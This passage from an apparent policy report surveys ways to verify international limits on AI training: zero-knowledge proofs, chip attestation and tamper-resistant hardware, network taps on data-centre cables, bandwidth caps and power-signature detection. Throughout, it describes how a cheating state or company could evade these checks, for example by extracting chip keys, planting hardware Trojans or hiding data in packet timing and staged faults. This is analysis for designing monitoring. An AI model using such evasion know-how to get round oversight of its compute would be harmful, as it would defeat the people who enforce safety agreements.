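Checking all the matrix multiplications in one step of Llama 3.1 405B in this way would take about 5.5 × 10¹⁸ elementary equations. The program instead checks 4,605 randomly chosen entries of each matrix product, and fewer in the attention layers, which reduces the total to about 2.6 × 10¹³. If 1% of the entries in a product are wrong, the chance that all 4,605 checks miss them is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰.

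For a compute threshold, the Prover also declares a maximum number of FLOP in advance. Each proof includes a running total and is valid only if that total is below the maximum. A Prover could try to understate the total by training a larger model than it declared, but openings of the weights and intermediate values would not match the declared specification. If it left steps out of its report, the taps would still count the traffic from those steps.

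Unreported data takes a little more sampling to find. If the Prover trains on α times as much data as it declared, the chance that Q random checks of the inputs expose it is

1 − α^(−Q).

With 99% probability, two checks catch a tenfold excess, seven catch a twofold excess, and 49 catch a 10% excess. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checks limited to the compute threshold would cost $15,000 to $25,000 for a $100 million training run.

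### How far the estimates can be trusted

Nobody has built the system yet. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that it would add 2 to 10% to the developer's training costs. Most of this overhead comes from making training deterministic, which they measured on a model with 7 billion parameters. Their proving times assume that a chip can prove about a million elementary equations per second, which they say may be optimistic. They estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, or until mid-2029, and expect custom verification chips to take six to ten years.

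Much of the difference between an overhead of a few percent and one of a factor of 5 × 10⁵ comes from proving less. By their estimates, a proof covering all layers of one step would occupy 1,024 chips for seven hours and cost about $14,000. Proving every step of a 100,000-step run would cost $1.4 billion, fourteen times as much as the training. They instead propose 10,000 checks of single operations, several hundred checks of one or a few layers and only ten of full steps, for about $326,000.

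The paper's security analysis covers a more thorough audit, in which the Verifier tests 1,000 random steps. If 1% of the steps are false, the chance of missing all of them is about 4 × 10⁻⁵. Testing that many steps in full would cost about $14 million, well above the price of the proposed mix. A single false step among 100,000 would still escape detection 99% of the time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept this and call the result "detection-grade" because it lacks the near-certainty people usually expect from cryptography. As with recomputation, that may be enough against a covert adversary that would have to falsify many steps, but not against one that needs to falsify only one.

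Honest developers also risk false alarms. Chips occasionally make silent errors, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect between 100 and 1,000 of them in a run of this size. If each error fell in a different step, an audit of 1,000 steps out of 100,000 would encounter between one and ten of them on average. The researchers list distinguishing such errors from cheating as an unsolved problem.

The greatest technical uncertainty is backpropagation, the part of training that works out how to change each weight. Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of it for a full language model in the floating-point arithmetic that chips use. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' first target is a model with one million parameters, about 400,000 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B. They say that a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol.

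Even if that works, the design covers only the initial training of dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. It leaves out:

- **Mixture-of-experts models.** A part of the model called the router decides during training which of several subnetworks, or experts, will process each token. The specification can't list these choices in advance, so the Prover would have to commit to them as they happen and prove them too. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two large Chinese models, work this way.
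- **Reinforcement learning.** The proof would have to cover the model's attempts and their grading as well as the updates. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest starting with mathematics and programming tasks that a fixed program can grade.
- **Training across several data centres.** The design assumes that the Verifier can observe every link between servers. When a run spans several sites, different organisations may control parts of the network.
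- **Traffic inside a server.** Chips in the same server exchange data over internal links that the taps can't see. When developers split a layer across these chips, there is no independent record of that part of the work.

It makes sense for research to start with the initial training of dense models, because they are simpler and every later version of a model depends on its initial training, but this leaves serious gaps for enforcement. A company could have valid proofs for the initial training and then use a large amount of computation for reinforcement learning that the proofs don't cover. The basic design also doesn't prove that the starting weights were random. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues outline an extension to prove this, but it isn't ready for use.

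### Correct declarations and complete ones

The IAEA distinguishes between checking that a state's declarations are correct and checking that they are complete, and Baker and colleagues based their list of verification goals on that distinction. A zero-knowledge proof, like a successful recomputation, can show that a declaration is correct but not that it is complete. This would still be true if proofs took less computation or covered every step of the declared training.

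In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, traffic that matches no declared run could reveal extra training in the monitored cluster. That evidence would come from the taps, so it would not cover clusters without them. To show that a declaration is complete with the help of proofs, the Verifier needs an independent record of what each chip was doing and when. The Verifier could then demand a proof for every large block of work in the record and investigate if one is missing.

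## Hardware security: chips that report on their own activity

The chips themselves could keep the independent record that a Verifier needs. A chip handles every calculation in its share of a training run, so it could log more detail than any outside instrument. Baker and colleagues judge that security features built into chips could eventually allow smaller margins of error than any other form of verification. However, the chip's record may be hard to trust, because the Prover keeps the chip in its own building and a company in one of the rival states may well have designed it.

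### From a burned-in key to a signed report

Attestation, a chip's signed statement about which software it is running, takes four steps, each of which relies on the one before:

1. During manufacture, the maker burns a secret key into the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check the chip's signatures, but producing them takes the secret key.
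2. When the chip starts, a small permanent program checks the maker's signature on the firmware and refuses to run it if the signature is invalid. The firmware can check the next layer of software in the same way. Engineers call this verified boot or secure boot.
3. The chip computes a hash of each piece of software as it loads. Together these hashes form the measurement.
4. The Verifier sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs the measurement together with that number. The Verifier checks the signature against the maker's certificate and compares the measurement with the hash of the software it expected. The random number prevents the Prover from reusing an old report.

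Nvidia's H100 already has all of these parts, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). Chips also need a defence against old firmware that the maker signed before discovering it was flawed. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes one in which the chip stores a version number in secure memory and accepts only firmware with a newer version number.

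The signed report identifies software by its hash but doesn't describe what the software does. The report can support a claim about FLOP only if the Verifier has already examined a program with that hash and confirmed that it counts FLOP correctly. A Prover won't hand over its training code for inspection. It could instead run a small public logging program underneath the private code and have the chip attest to the logger, which is roughly how Shavit's snapshot firmware would work. Baker and colleagues describe one problem with such a logger as unsolved, which is how it could determine what the private code is doing if the Prover has disguised it.

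### What today's chips can attest

A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor that protects code and data from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the machine's owner. Cloud companies sell this feature as confidential computing, mainly to customers who don't want the cloud company to see their data. Intel's SGX isolates a single program, and its newer TDX isolates a whole virtual machine. Nvidia's H100 is more relevant to AI because its trusted environment is on the AI chip itself.

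*AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI of a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers in May, says that these features let a company prove that nobody has altered the code on its chips, that the chips have loaded the expected model, and that they are running it in an encrypted environment. A regulator could use such a proof to confirm that the model a company is selling is the one that outside evaluators tested. Verifying a limit on training also requires a trustworthy count of operations from every chip in the run.

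Confidential computing doesn't yet work at the scale of large training runs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, April 2025) noted that confidential computing on AI chips did not support work spread over several chips, and that Nvidia had suggested its next generation would. A year later, FAR.AI's summary still described current versions as typically unsuitable for large-scale training or for running the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

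The H100 also has counters that track its FLOP, data traffic and power consumption. A reliable FLOP counter would give regulators an independent measure of utilisation, which company reports don't provide. But Nvidia built these counters for debugging, and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest basis for metering a chip whose owner is hostile. They might be good enough for a domestic regulator dealing with a cooperative cloud provider.

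A chip with attestation switched off sends no report, so the Verifier has to know which chips exist and count a missing report as a failed check.

### Hardware built for verification

Petrie and colleagues propose a more capable system called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. It puts the AI chip and its memory in a sealed enclosure with an auditable second processor, called the guarantee processor. All data and instructions going to and from the AI chip pass through this processor, which can read, log, encrypt and sign them.

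In a training run on thousands of chips, each guarantee processor would count the operations on its own chip. The processors would exchange signed and encrypted counts, add them up and give the Verifier a single statement, such as "this model took fewer than 10²⁴ FLOP". The Verifier would learn as little as it would from a zero-knowledge proof, and the Prover would avoid the enormous amount of computation that such proofs require. But the Verifier would have to trust the hardware as well as the mathematics.

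The devices could also help show that nobody has ever trained a model above the limit on a given set of chips, which recomputation and zero-knowledge proofs can't establish alone. If the owner or a treaty required it, the guarantee processor could block forbidden runs as well as report on activity. Petrie and colleagues suggest that devices could stop working unless they receive a firmware update about every three months, which would keep the rules current. They propose requiring signatures from several states, because whoever signs the updates could switch off the chips.

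Petrie and Aarne wanted the system ready by 2027, in time for the large data centres now under construction. That now looks very unlikely. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software*, a forecast written around the start of 2026, reported roughly $4 million in funding and a successful demonstration of an early prototype, both in November 2024, but found no active flexHEG projects. According to Ansari, nobody has yet manufactured the full design or tested it against physical attacks.

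Offline licensing is simpler. A chip receives a signed licence for a certain amount of computation and stops, or slows sharply, when it has used up the allowance. Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design with thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip. Each block checks licences and controls a piece of circuitry that the chip needs. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would amount to about half a percent of an H100's transistors. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for protection against physical attacks.

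A licence shows only that the chip did no more computation than the licence allowed, not what it computed. Licensing becomes more informative if renewal depends on other evidence. A thousand H100s take about twelve days to reach the draft treaty's limit, so if each licence covered one day's work, the owner would need about a dozen renewals to get there. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the issuer could withhold renewals until auditors had evidence that recent use was within the rules. They think a firmware update might add a basic but less secure version of licensing to existing chips.

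Both flexHEG and licensing need physical protection. A tamper-evident enclosure shows afterwards that someone has opened it. A tamper-responsive one erases the chip's keys during the attack, and can also destroy the chip by blowing tiny fuses. Petrie and Aarne match these to two kinds of opponent. Tamper evidence is enough against a covert adversary, as long as inspectors check for traces. A state that is ready to break the agreement openly doesn't care about traces, so only a chip that disables itself could enforce its promises about future use. Early enclosures might consist of little more than locks, seals, sensors and cameras.

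Ansari's April 2026 study compares 20 mechanisms for governing AI through hardware and rates each on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means that working prototypes or products exist. "Near-term" means that engineering work remains but no basic research. "Requires R&D" means that an idea is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" means that it has no clear route to one. The mechanisms closest to this section's subject rate as follows:

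| Mechanism | What it would establish | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation with commercial trusted environments | Which software a chip started | Near-term |
| Attestation of AI workloads, secure enough for regulation | Properties of a run, such as its total FLOP | Requires R&D |
| On-chip FLOP metering | How much computation a chip did | Requires R&D |
| flexHEG | Claims about whole runs, and that no forbidden run took place | Requires R&D |
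| Off-switches with licences | That a chip did no more than its licences allowed | Requires R&D |
| Runs that start only with several parties' signatures | That every party approved the run | Speculative |

The mechanisms that Ansari rates as deployable today are mostly administrative or external, such as billing records, power monitoring, physical inspection and export controls. Most mechanisms that a treaty between rivals would need are still at the research stage. Ansari based the ratings on published work, without a panel of experts, and secret work at chipmakers or intelligence agencies may be further along.

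### An owner with unlimited physical access

All of these designs place a secret inside a machine that the Prover owns. Unlike an intruder in a data centre, who has little time and one chance, the Prover can practise in its own laboratory on as many identical chips as it can afford to ruin, and tamper with the chips under inspection only when its method works reliably. If it extracts a chip's key, it can sign false reports in that chip's name, and the Verifier can't distinguish them from real ones.

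Researchers have already broken commercial trusted environments with physical attacks. The industry guarantees protection only against attacks by other software on the machine, including the operating system and the cloud provider's management software. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body that includes the major chipmakers, generally treats sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope, according to Ansari. This guarantee is sensible for a customer who worries that a cloud company will look at its data, but a Verifier needs protection from someone with physical access to the hardware.

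How much this matters depends on the Prover. Ansari expects signed firmware and secure boot to be enough against most companies that only want to avoid licence fees or reporting. Well-funded groups could physically attack selected chips. States have laboratories that can alter an individual chip's circuits, but Ansari argues that doing this to thousands of chips is economically implausible even for a state. Like Shavit, Ansari therefore asks only that an attack leave evidence that inspectors can find.

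That argument works better for high limits than for low ones. A run like Grok 4's would take many thousands of altered chips, but a hundred H100s could reach the draft treaty's limit in about four months, and a state might well be willing to alter that many. The argument also assumes that each chip must be altered separately. A software method, or a stolen key that signs firmware for every chip of a given model, would work on many chips with almost no extra effort.

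FAR.AI's summary concludes that if the adversary is a state, reports from trusted hardware inside its own data centre are probably not enough on their own. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about using existing chips for secure tests of AI models.

### One chip, two rival states

Even an unbreakable enclosure and a perfectly guarded data centre would not protect against a chip that was compromised before it arrived. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) associates hardware Trojans, which are malicious circuits hidden in a chip, mainly with design and manufacture, and side-channel attacks mainly with chips in use.

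Suppose China and the United States agree to rely on an American AI chip. When the chip is in an American data centre, China is the Verifier and has to worry that the maker added a way to fake its reports. When it is in a Chinese data centre, China is the Prover and has to worry that the chip leaks Chinese secrets or that the US government can turn it off. A Chinese chip would give the United States the same two worries.

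The maker could also falsify reports without a hidden circuit, because it controls the keys that sign firmware and certify each chip. It could sign firmware that misreports a chip's activity or certify a fake device, and its government could secretly order it to do so. The signatures would all be valid, so every step of the attestation chain would appear to work.

Physical examination provides only limited reassurance. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys defences against tampering from design through manufacturing and finds that none is sufficient on its own. According to Cankaya and colleagues' summary of the survey, the threats include malicious parts in designs bought from other companies, changes to the silicon and substitutions during packaging, and nobody can patch them once the chip is in use. There is no accepted way to prove that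 a complex chip has no hidden functions. Nuclear arms control researchers worked for about three decades on electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

If a maker had altered 1% of its chips, a random sample of 300 would contain at least one altered chip 95% of the time, and 300 H100s would have cost about $9 million at 2025 prices. Recognising the alteration in a chip with 80 billion transistors is harder than obtaining an altered chip. According to Baker and colleagues, even checking whether a scan of a chip's layout matches its published design is an open research problem.

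Thorough examination also destroys the chip. In *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, an online discussion, security researchers ask how anyone else could then confirm the examiner's finding. A state could announce that it had found a Trojan, and the rival it accused would have no chip left to examine.

Advocates have several answers. Petrie and colleagues want the guarantee processor to be open source and much simpler than the AI chip, with both sides reviewing its design and overseeing its production. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists three options: vetting an existing design, developing a new one together, and using redundant or adversarial designs. Ilhan and colleagues recommend combining many defences, concentrating them on the most critical chips and involving neutral authorities. These measures would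 make a secret compromise harder and riskier, which would help somewhat against a covert adversary. They would also require the chip industry to give foreign experts access to its factories and designs, which it guards about as closely as AI developers guard their weights. Cankaya and colleagues avoid the problem by designing monitors that don't need a processor both sides trust.

### Six to ten years

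Other estimates are close to the 6 to 10 years that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect for custom verification chips. Ansari estimates 6 to 8 years or more for the most important mechanisms, including up to 4 years of development and another 4 for the new chips to become widespread. Petrie and Aarne estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years for chips with built-in flexHEG to displace older ones at the frontier, but they count only from when the chipmakers begin serious work. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software* estimates 6 to 12 years for chips that withstand a state's attacks, and 3 to 8 for tamper-evident parts that companies add to existing machines and inspectors check occasionally.

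Delay could also make the chips harder to introduce. Governments can demand new features because so few companies make advanced chips. Ansari suggests that this leverage could fade by about 2032 if chipmaking spreads and training over ordinary internet connections improves quickly, or by about 2036 if both happen more slowly. On the faster schedule, governments would lose this leverage at about the time the first purpose-built chips became widespread.

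Petrie and colleagues concede that the technology may arrive too late, as critics expect, but argue that the research would be useful before the full system exists. Better hardware security protects model weights from theft, and a version too weak for a treaty could still help a domestic regulator. Even a small batch of trusted chips would let rival states test each other's models without seeing the weights. Such a batch might also supply the secure cluster that recomputation needs, which would be a much smaller job than replacing the world's AI chips. Institute for Progress' *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* calls for a publicly backed, open research programme and argues that the same features would let companies export chips more widely while protecting their intellectual property.

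These are good reasons to fund the work, but they don't mean that a treaty signed in the next few years could rely on such chips. According to the commentary on *Article VII*, a draft treaty provision from If Anyone Builds It, chip owners could probably bypass current remote monitoring, and until the technology matures, states would need either continuous on-site monitoring or an agreement to keep the chips switched off.

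## Engineering designs: monitors on a data centre's network cables

Until a Verifier can trust what chips report about themselves, it can monitor the cables that connect them to the outside world. A large data centre may hold 100,000 chips, but all data entering or leaving it, including training data, customers' questions and finished weights, crosses a few optical fibres at the edge of the site. If data can't leave the building any other way and a network tap on each fibre hashes all the traffic, the hashes prevent the Prover from changing the record of that traffic later. The Verifier can then pick any part of the record and ask which declared work produced it.

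The Prover can still run an undeclared job inside the building, but the taps make the results hard to use. The results have to leave through a monitored cable, and the Prover then has to explain traffic that no declared work would have produced. The most detailed design is the Secure Gateway Device, which Cankaya and colleagues designed for data centres that serve a language model to customers and presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026.

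### One packet's path through the gateway

Networks carry data in packets. Each packet has a header, which holds addresses and bookkeeping numbers, and a payload, which holds the content. A packet with a customer's question for a chatbot would go through four steps:

1. The packet reaches the site encrypted. A server at the edge decrypts it and passes it to the gateway.
2. The gateway overwrites every header field that a sender can choose freely, because those choices could spell out a hidden message. It sets unused space to zero, fills the other fields with random numbers, and keeps a table for matching the reply to the original connection.
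3. The gateway holds the packet briefly and releases it on a fixed schedule, since the gaps between packets could also carry a message. The delay is short compared with the time a model takes to write an answer.
4. The gateway hashes the payload, usually together with the payloads of many other packets, and sends the hash to the Verifier over a separate fibre. Nothing else goes to the Verifier.

The question then goes to the chips, and the answer returns by the same route. If the site also encrypts its internal traffic, the gateway hashes the encrypted version, and the Prover keeps the keys so that it can decrypt the record later.

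Months later, the Verifier may pick that hash for a check. A secure cluster, like the one for repeating training, then runs the declared model on the same questions and tests whether the resulting traffic has the same hash. The sampling arithmetic is the same as for training records. The checks also indicate how much of the monitored cluster's time the declared work took, and so how much was left for other work.

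A hash hides a message only if nobody can guess the message. A language model may have a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, and many services send an answer one token at a time. If the gateway hashed each of these messages separately, the Verifier could hash every possible token in advance and read the answers by matching the hashes. Cankaya and colleagues would prevent this by putting at least ten tokens in each message or by covering about 100 packets with each hash.

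### How each side checks the other's devices

Since rival states can't easily agree on a chip that both trust, Cankaya and colleagues designed the gateway to work without one. It relies on passive optical splitters. The simplest kind is two glass fibres fused together so that part of the light in one crosses into the other. It contains no electronics or software, and an inspector can examine it with a microscope.

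The Verifier relies on the processor that computes the hashes, so the Prover has reason to fear that this processor also sends out secrets. A splitter on the fibre that carries the hashes gives the Prover a copy of everything sent over it. The Prover already has the original traffic, so it can compute the hashes itself and confirm that the fibre carries nothing else.

A malicious processor could still signal through the timing or brightness of the light. The Prover therefore adds its own device, which receives the hashes and sends them on with fresh light at regular intervals. This device could alter the hashes, so a second splitter after it returns a copy to the Verifier's processor, which compares the hashes it sent with the ones that came out of the device.

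The random numbers in the packet headers need similar care, because if one side chose them, it could hide a message in them. Predictable numbers would also be unsafe, since outsiders could use them to hijack connections. Each side's device picks a number and publishes a commitment to it. Once both have committed, they reveal their numbers and combine them bit by bit, with a 1 wherever the two differ. If the Prover picked 1011 and the Verifier picked 0110, the result is 1101. It is random as long as either side chose randomly, and neither side can control it, because each committed before seeing the other's number. The devices prepare these numbers in bulk, and both sides can check through splitters that the gateway uses them in order.

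Each side still has to trust a processor of its own. Cankaya and colleagues suggest using FPGAs, chips whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture, because a saboteur in the factory can't know in advance which circuit to attack.

### Outer and inner cables

The outer cables are the cheapest place to put taps. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that the equipment for a site with 200,000 chips would cost about $885,000, even if the site's traffic were 100 times the volume of the text its models produce. That is about 0.01% of the $9.3 billion it cost to build xAI's Colossus 1 data centre.

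Taps on the cables between servers would give a more direct view of training, because the chips constantly exchange intermediate results over them. The zero-knowledge design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues depends on such taps. Cankaya estimates that tapping the links between chips would cost 0.2% to 1.5% as much as the data centre itself, depending on how deep in the network the taps are. These links carry too much data to store in full, so the taps would have to record random samples. Engineers also don't yet know whether the fibres carry enough light for splitters to divert some to the taps.

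Optical splitters can't tap the copper wires that increasingly connect chips in the same rack. Google's groups of connected chips can contain more than 9,000 chips, and a whole frontier training run could take place inside one group without its data crossing a tap between groups. As of November 2026, Xia and colleagues knew of no published design for committing to this internal traffic as it travels.

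### A complete inspection system

The gateway only collects evidence. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, June 2026) describes a wider system in which the Verifier records everything and examines random samples later. The paper is a working draft, published to attract corrections. It assumes that both sides are states with the best hackers in the world. The hardest violation the system is meant to catch is the use of an approved model for a banned purpose. If the system can detect that, it should also detect an undeclared training run.

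The Verifier begins an inspection by sending a random selection of hashes through a one-way link to an evaluation room inside the Prover's site. The Prover supplies the matching data and a list of what each stretch of traffic contained. Because the room is on the site, confidential data never leaves, even in encrypted form.

The Prover, the Verifier and a third party each provide a small cluster for the room, and the clusters use parts from different suppliers. All three clusters receive the same data, repeat the work and compare their verdicts before anything leaves the room. If they find no problem, the only output may be the list of hashes they checked.

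Repeating the work quickly requires AI chips, which are too complex for anyone to trust fully. Each party therefore pairs its fast, untrusted machine with a very simple trusted one. The simple machine gives the fast one the inputs but not the Prover's claimed result, then compares the fast machine's output with that result itself, so a compromised AI chip can pass the check only by computing the right answer.

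Taps miss data that stays in place, such as the weights of a secretly trained model on the cluster's own disks. The overview suggests memory wipes as an optional addition to address this. The servers fill all their memory with random data that can't be compressed, and the Verifier then asks for randomly chosen pieces under a deadline. A server that has kept something else will be missing some of the random data. Fetching a missing piece from another server takes one or two microseconds, compared with roughly a tenth of a microsecond from local memory. The servers couldn't do other work during a wipe, which would take tens of minutes for a group's working memory and hours for its disks.

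Guards, cameras and sensors protect the whole arrangement by monitoring who enters, which machines people touch and whether the servers give off suspicious radio signals or sounds. Inspectors also examine random samples of the splitters and other optical parts. The Prover could practise an attack on copies of the equipment, as it could with chips, but it would still have to defeat every layer at once, and a single failure could expose it.

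Cankaya aims for a system that costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, and that takes weeks or months to deploy. Researchers expect purpose-built chips to take six to ten years. Nobody has tested Cankaya's targets on a working system. At a site like Colossus 1, 1% of the hardware cost would be roughly $93 million. Taps on the outer cables would cost about a hundredth of that, so the total depends mainly on the cost of sealing and guarding the building and equipping the evaluation room.

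Much of the technology exists in some form, but nobody has assembled it into a system that two hostile states could use:

| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Commercial products; the German stock exchange uses 60 devices to record its traffic | A version tested against hostile states |
| Secure gateway | A software simulation that handles 39 megabits a second | Hardware; a typical cable at the edge carries 100 gigabits a second |
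| Cleaning of headers and timing | A reprogrammable switch, built for an owner who trusts it | A version with fixed circuits |
| Evaluation room | A prototype of a small device that checks a larger processor's work before releasing the output | A room with three independent clusters |
| Memory wipes | Early experiments by the engineering firm Amodo Design | Proof that response times can distinguish one server's memory from another's |

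Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team to need a few months to build a demonstration gateway. The overview leaves open some problems that are less about electronics, such as how to install and power the equipment without giving either side a chance to tamper with it, and how to raise an alarm securely when the two sides' processors disagree.

### A sealed building

The gateway is useless if the Prover has another way to get data out. Computers give off radio waves and sound and cause small changes in the current on their power lines, and the Prover could use these to leak data because it controls the building. Cankaya recommends radio jamming and power-line filters. The aim is to keep hidden leaks below a few kilobits a second, because preventing them completely is much harder.

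At one kilobit a second, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 200 years to leak, so the limit is strict enough to keep a large model inside the data centre. But text is much smaller than weights, and the same leak could carry nearly 60 tokens a second, enough for a secretly trained model to send out useful answers. Cankaya and colleagues leave the harm from such small leaks to later work. The gateway also doesn't limit hidden messages in incoming traffic, because customers can write whatever they like.

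The evaluation room needs much stricter protection, because the Verifier's machines handle the Prover's weights and customer data there, and even a few leaked bits could matter. The room might hold only three racks, which are far easier to guard than a data centre.

Cankaya and colleagues explicitly leave hidden data centres out of their design.

### A complete and repeatable record

The Prover has to keep all the hashed traffic for as long as the Verifier may ask for it. Cankaya and colleagues calculated an upper limit on the storage needed for 100,000 H100-generation chips serving customers around the clock. Each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second, and the standard format wraps each token in about 200 bytes. A year's output comes to 1.26 million terabytes, which would fill 45,000 hard drives. These would have cost about €22.5 million in early 2026, less than 1% of the cost of such a site.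 More efficient formatting could reduce the volume by several orders of magnitude. Storage is therefore affordable for text services, though privacy law may limit how long a company can keep its customers' conversations.

Repeating the answers exactly is harder. As with training records, any tolerance for small differences gives the Prover room to cheat, here by hiding information in the answers. The best earlier method limits this leak to about 0.1 bits per token. In a cluster of 200,000 chips working at full capacity, that is 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a terabyte in under three days. That rate assumes the worst case, in which the Prover controls every answer, but it far exceeds the other leaks that Cankaya and colleagues expect from the gateway.

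Exact repetition would close this gap, and recent results are encouraging. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran several families of language models on ordinary software and got identical results whenever the type of chip, the software, the number format and the division of work among chips stayed the same. The rounding also depends on how many requests a chip processes together, but not on their content. The Prover would therefore have to log only one extra number, the count of requests, for each pass through the model.

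The Verifier may not need the same chips as the Prover. Badash and colleagues reproduced Nvidia's matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor, and Cankaya's emulator extends this to a full pass through a model with 4 billion parameters. The emulator hasn't been optimised for speed, which limits how many samples a Verifier could check. Some routines for compressed models add numbers in whatever order they arrive, so their results differ from run to run, and the Prover would have to avoid these routines.

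*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) is more cautious. It lists many more things to log, including the state of the cache, the order of requests and the exact software drivers, and warns that even a complete log doesn't guarantee an identical result. Cankaya's experiments show that exact repetition is possible under controlled conditions, but a commercial service that changes its software every week would be a harder test.

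### Telling faults from violations

Even with exact repetition, a failed check doesn't show why it failed. Cankaya distinguishes three outcomes. If the Prover can't produce data that matches a hash, it has failed the check outright. If the data matches but the repeated computation gives a different answer, the Prover may have lied about the work, or something may have malfunctioned. If the three clusters in the evaluation room disagree, no result leaves the room and the disagreement triggers an investigation.

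Repeating the check can reveal a temporary fault in the evaluation room. Repetition won't help if a chip made a silent error during the original work, because the hash records the wrong answer. A single such mismatch looks the same as a small act of cheating, so the Verifier has to look for patterns across mismatches.

A Prover could, for example, stage a hardware failure to cut an answer short, and the point at which the answer stops could carry a hidden message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate from Meta's experience with Llama 3 that a cluster of 200,000 chips has about 96 unexpected failures a day. If real failures are independent and the Verifier knows their normal rate, it could detect ten staged failures a day within about two weeks, but one a day could go unnoticed for more than two years. Each staged failure could carry only about 13 bits, so even if the Prover staged all 96, it would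 leak around one kilobit a day, far too little to transfer a model's weights.

The Verifier could misuse faults as well. It could deliberately make its cluster in the evaluation room disagree, and the missing result would leak one bit of information about the Prover's data to the Verifier. The two sides therefore need to agree in advance on how many faults they will tolerate from each other's equipment.

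Cankaya wants the parties to test the system before deployment, learn which false alarms are typical, and agree on steps for revealing more and more data until the cause of an alarm is clear. The overview doesn't specify these steps, and they may be harder to negotiate than the equipment. Deterrence weakens if the Verifier accepts "malfunction" too readily, because a covert adversary can then explain away the evidence, but the agreement won't last long if the Verifier treats every error as a violation.

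### Limiting the bandwidth between servers

A simpler method, already mentioned as a safeguard for chips exempt from inspection, is to limit how much data can pass between small groups of chips. This doesn't require a record of the traffic. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* works through an example with groups of 128 H100s, each large enough to run Llama 3.1 405B.

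In conventional training, each group processes different data and then shares its gradients, the corrections to the weights, with the others. Each of the 405 billion weights has its own correction, so a group has to send and receive about 812 gigabytes every 6.2 seconds. A group that is answering questions has to exchange only text.

| Traffic for one group of 128 chips | Data per second |
|---|---|
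| Conventional training | 131 gigabytes |
| Training with far less communication | 13.1 megabytes |
| Proposed limit | 125 kilobytes |
| Answering questions in text | 85 kilobytes |

The second row covers newer methods that share corrections less often and compress them. Together, these changes might reduce the traffic 10,000-fold, but the limit would still slow training about a hundredfold. Conventional training would be impractical because sharing one set of corrections would take 75 days.

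Loading a new model would also take 75 days at that speed, so operators would need an occasional fast connection, perhaps once every 48 hours. Inspectors wouldn't need to see any code, data or weights. The proposal rates the method as highly feasible within two years. However, the method needs a seal around every group, and services that generate images or video might exceed the limit.

The method is less effective against reinforcement learning, because most of the computation in such training is inference, which a limit designed to allow inference would also permit. In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, Clymer concludes that the existing prototypes would probably do little to slow it. Stricter versions of memory wipes, recomputation or accounting for the chips' time could slow it, but Clymer knew of no prototype that met the necessary thresholds. In a later note, Clymer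 judged that developers could probably get some of these stricter versions ready at short notice.

A bandwidth limit is therefore most useful against the initial training of a new model, and does much less to stop a company from improving a model it already has.

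## Experiments: telling training from inference by power and telemetry

A bandwidth limit slows training but doesn't show the Verifier whether any is happening. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues restricts training but not inference, and the same chips do both. However, training and inference use electricity in different patterns. Four papers published between June and November 2026 tested whether a sensor could recognise the training pattern even when the operator tried to hide it. Their methods don't require the Prover's code, data or weights.

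### The rhythm of training

To answer a question, the chips only run data forward through the model. Training adds a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and then a weight update. Training therefore uses about three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text.

Total energy use still doesn't reveal training, because a chip that answers three times as many questions uses as much as one that is training. It doesn't tightly limit hidden work either. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* uses measurements on A100 chips to calculate that, in the worst case, a power reading cannot rule out hidden computation equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. That figure falls to 0.059 under the strictest conditions, which include the Verifier repeating the declared work. If that lower fraction also applied to ten thousand H100s,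 the hidden computation could include more than four training runs at the draft treaty's limit every ninety days.

How power changes over time is more informative. During a weight update, a chip moves a lot of data in and out of memory but does little arithmetic, so its current briefly drops. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) found this dip to be the clearest sign of training on a single chip.

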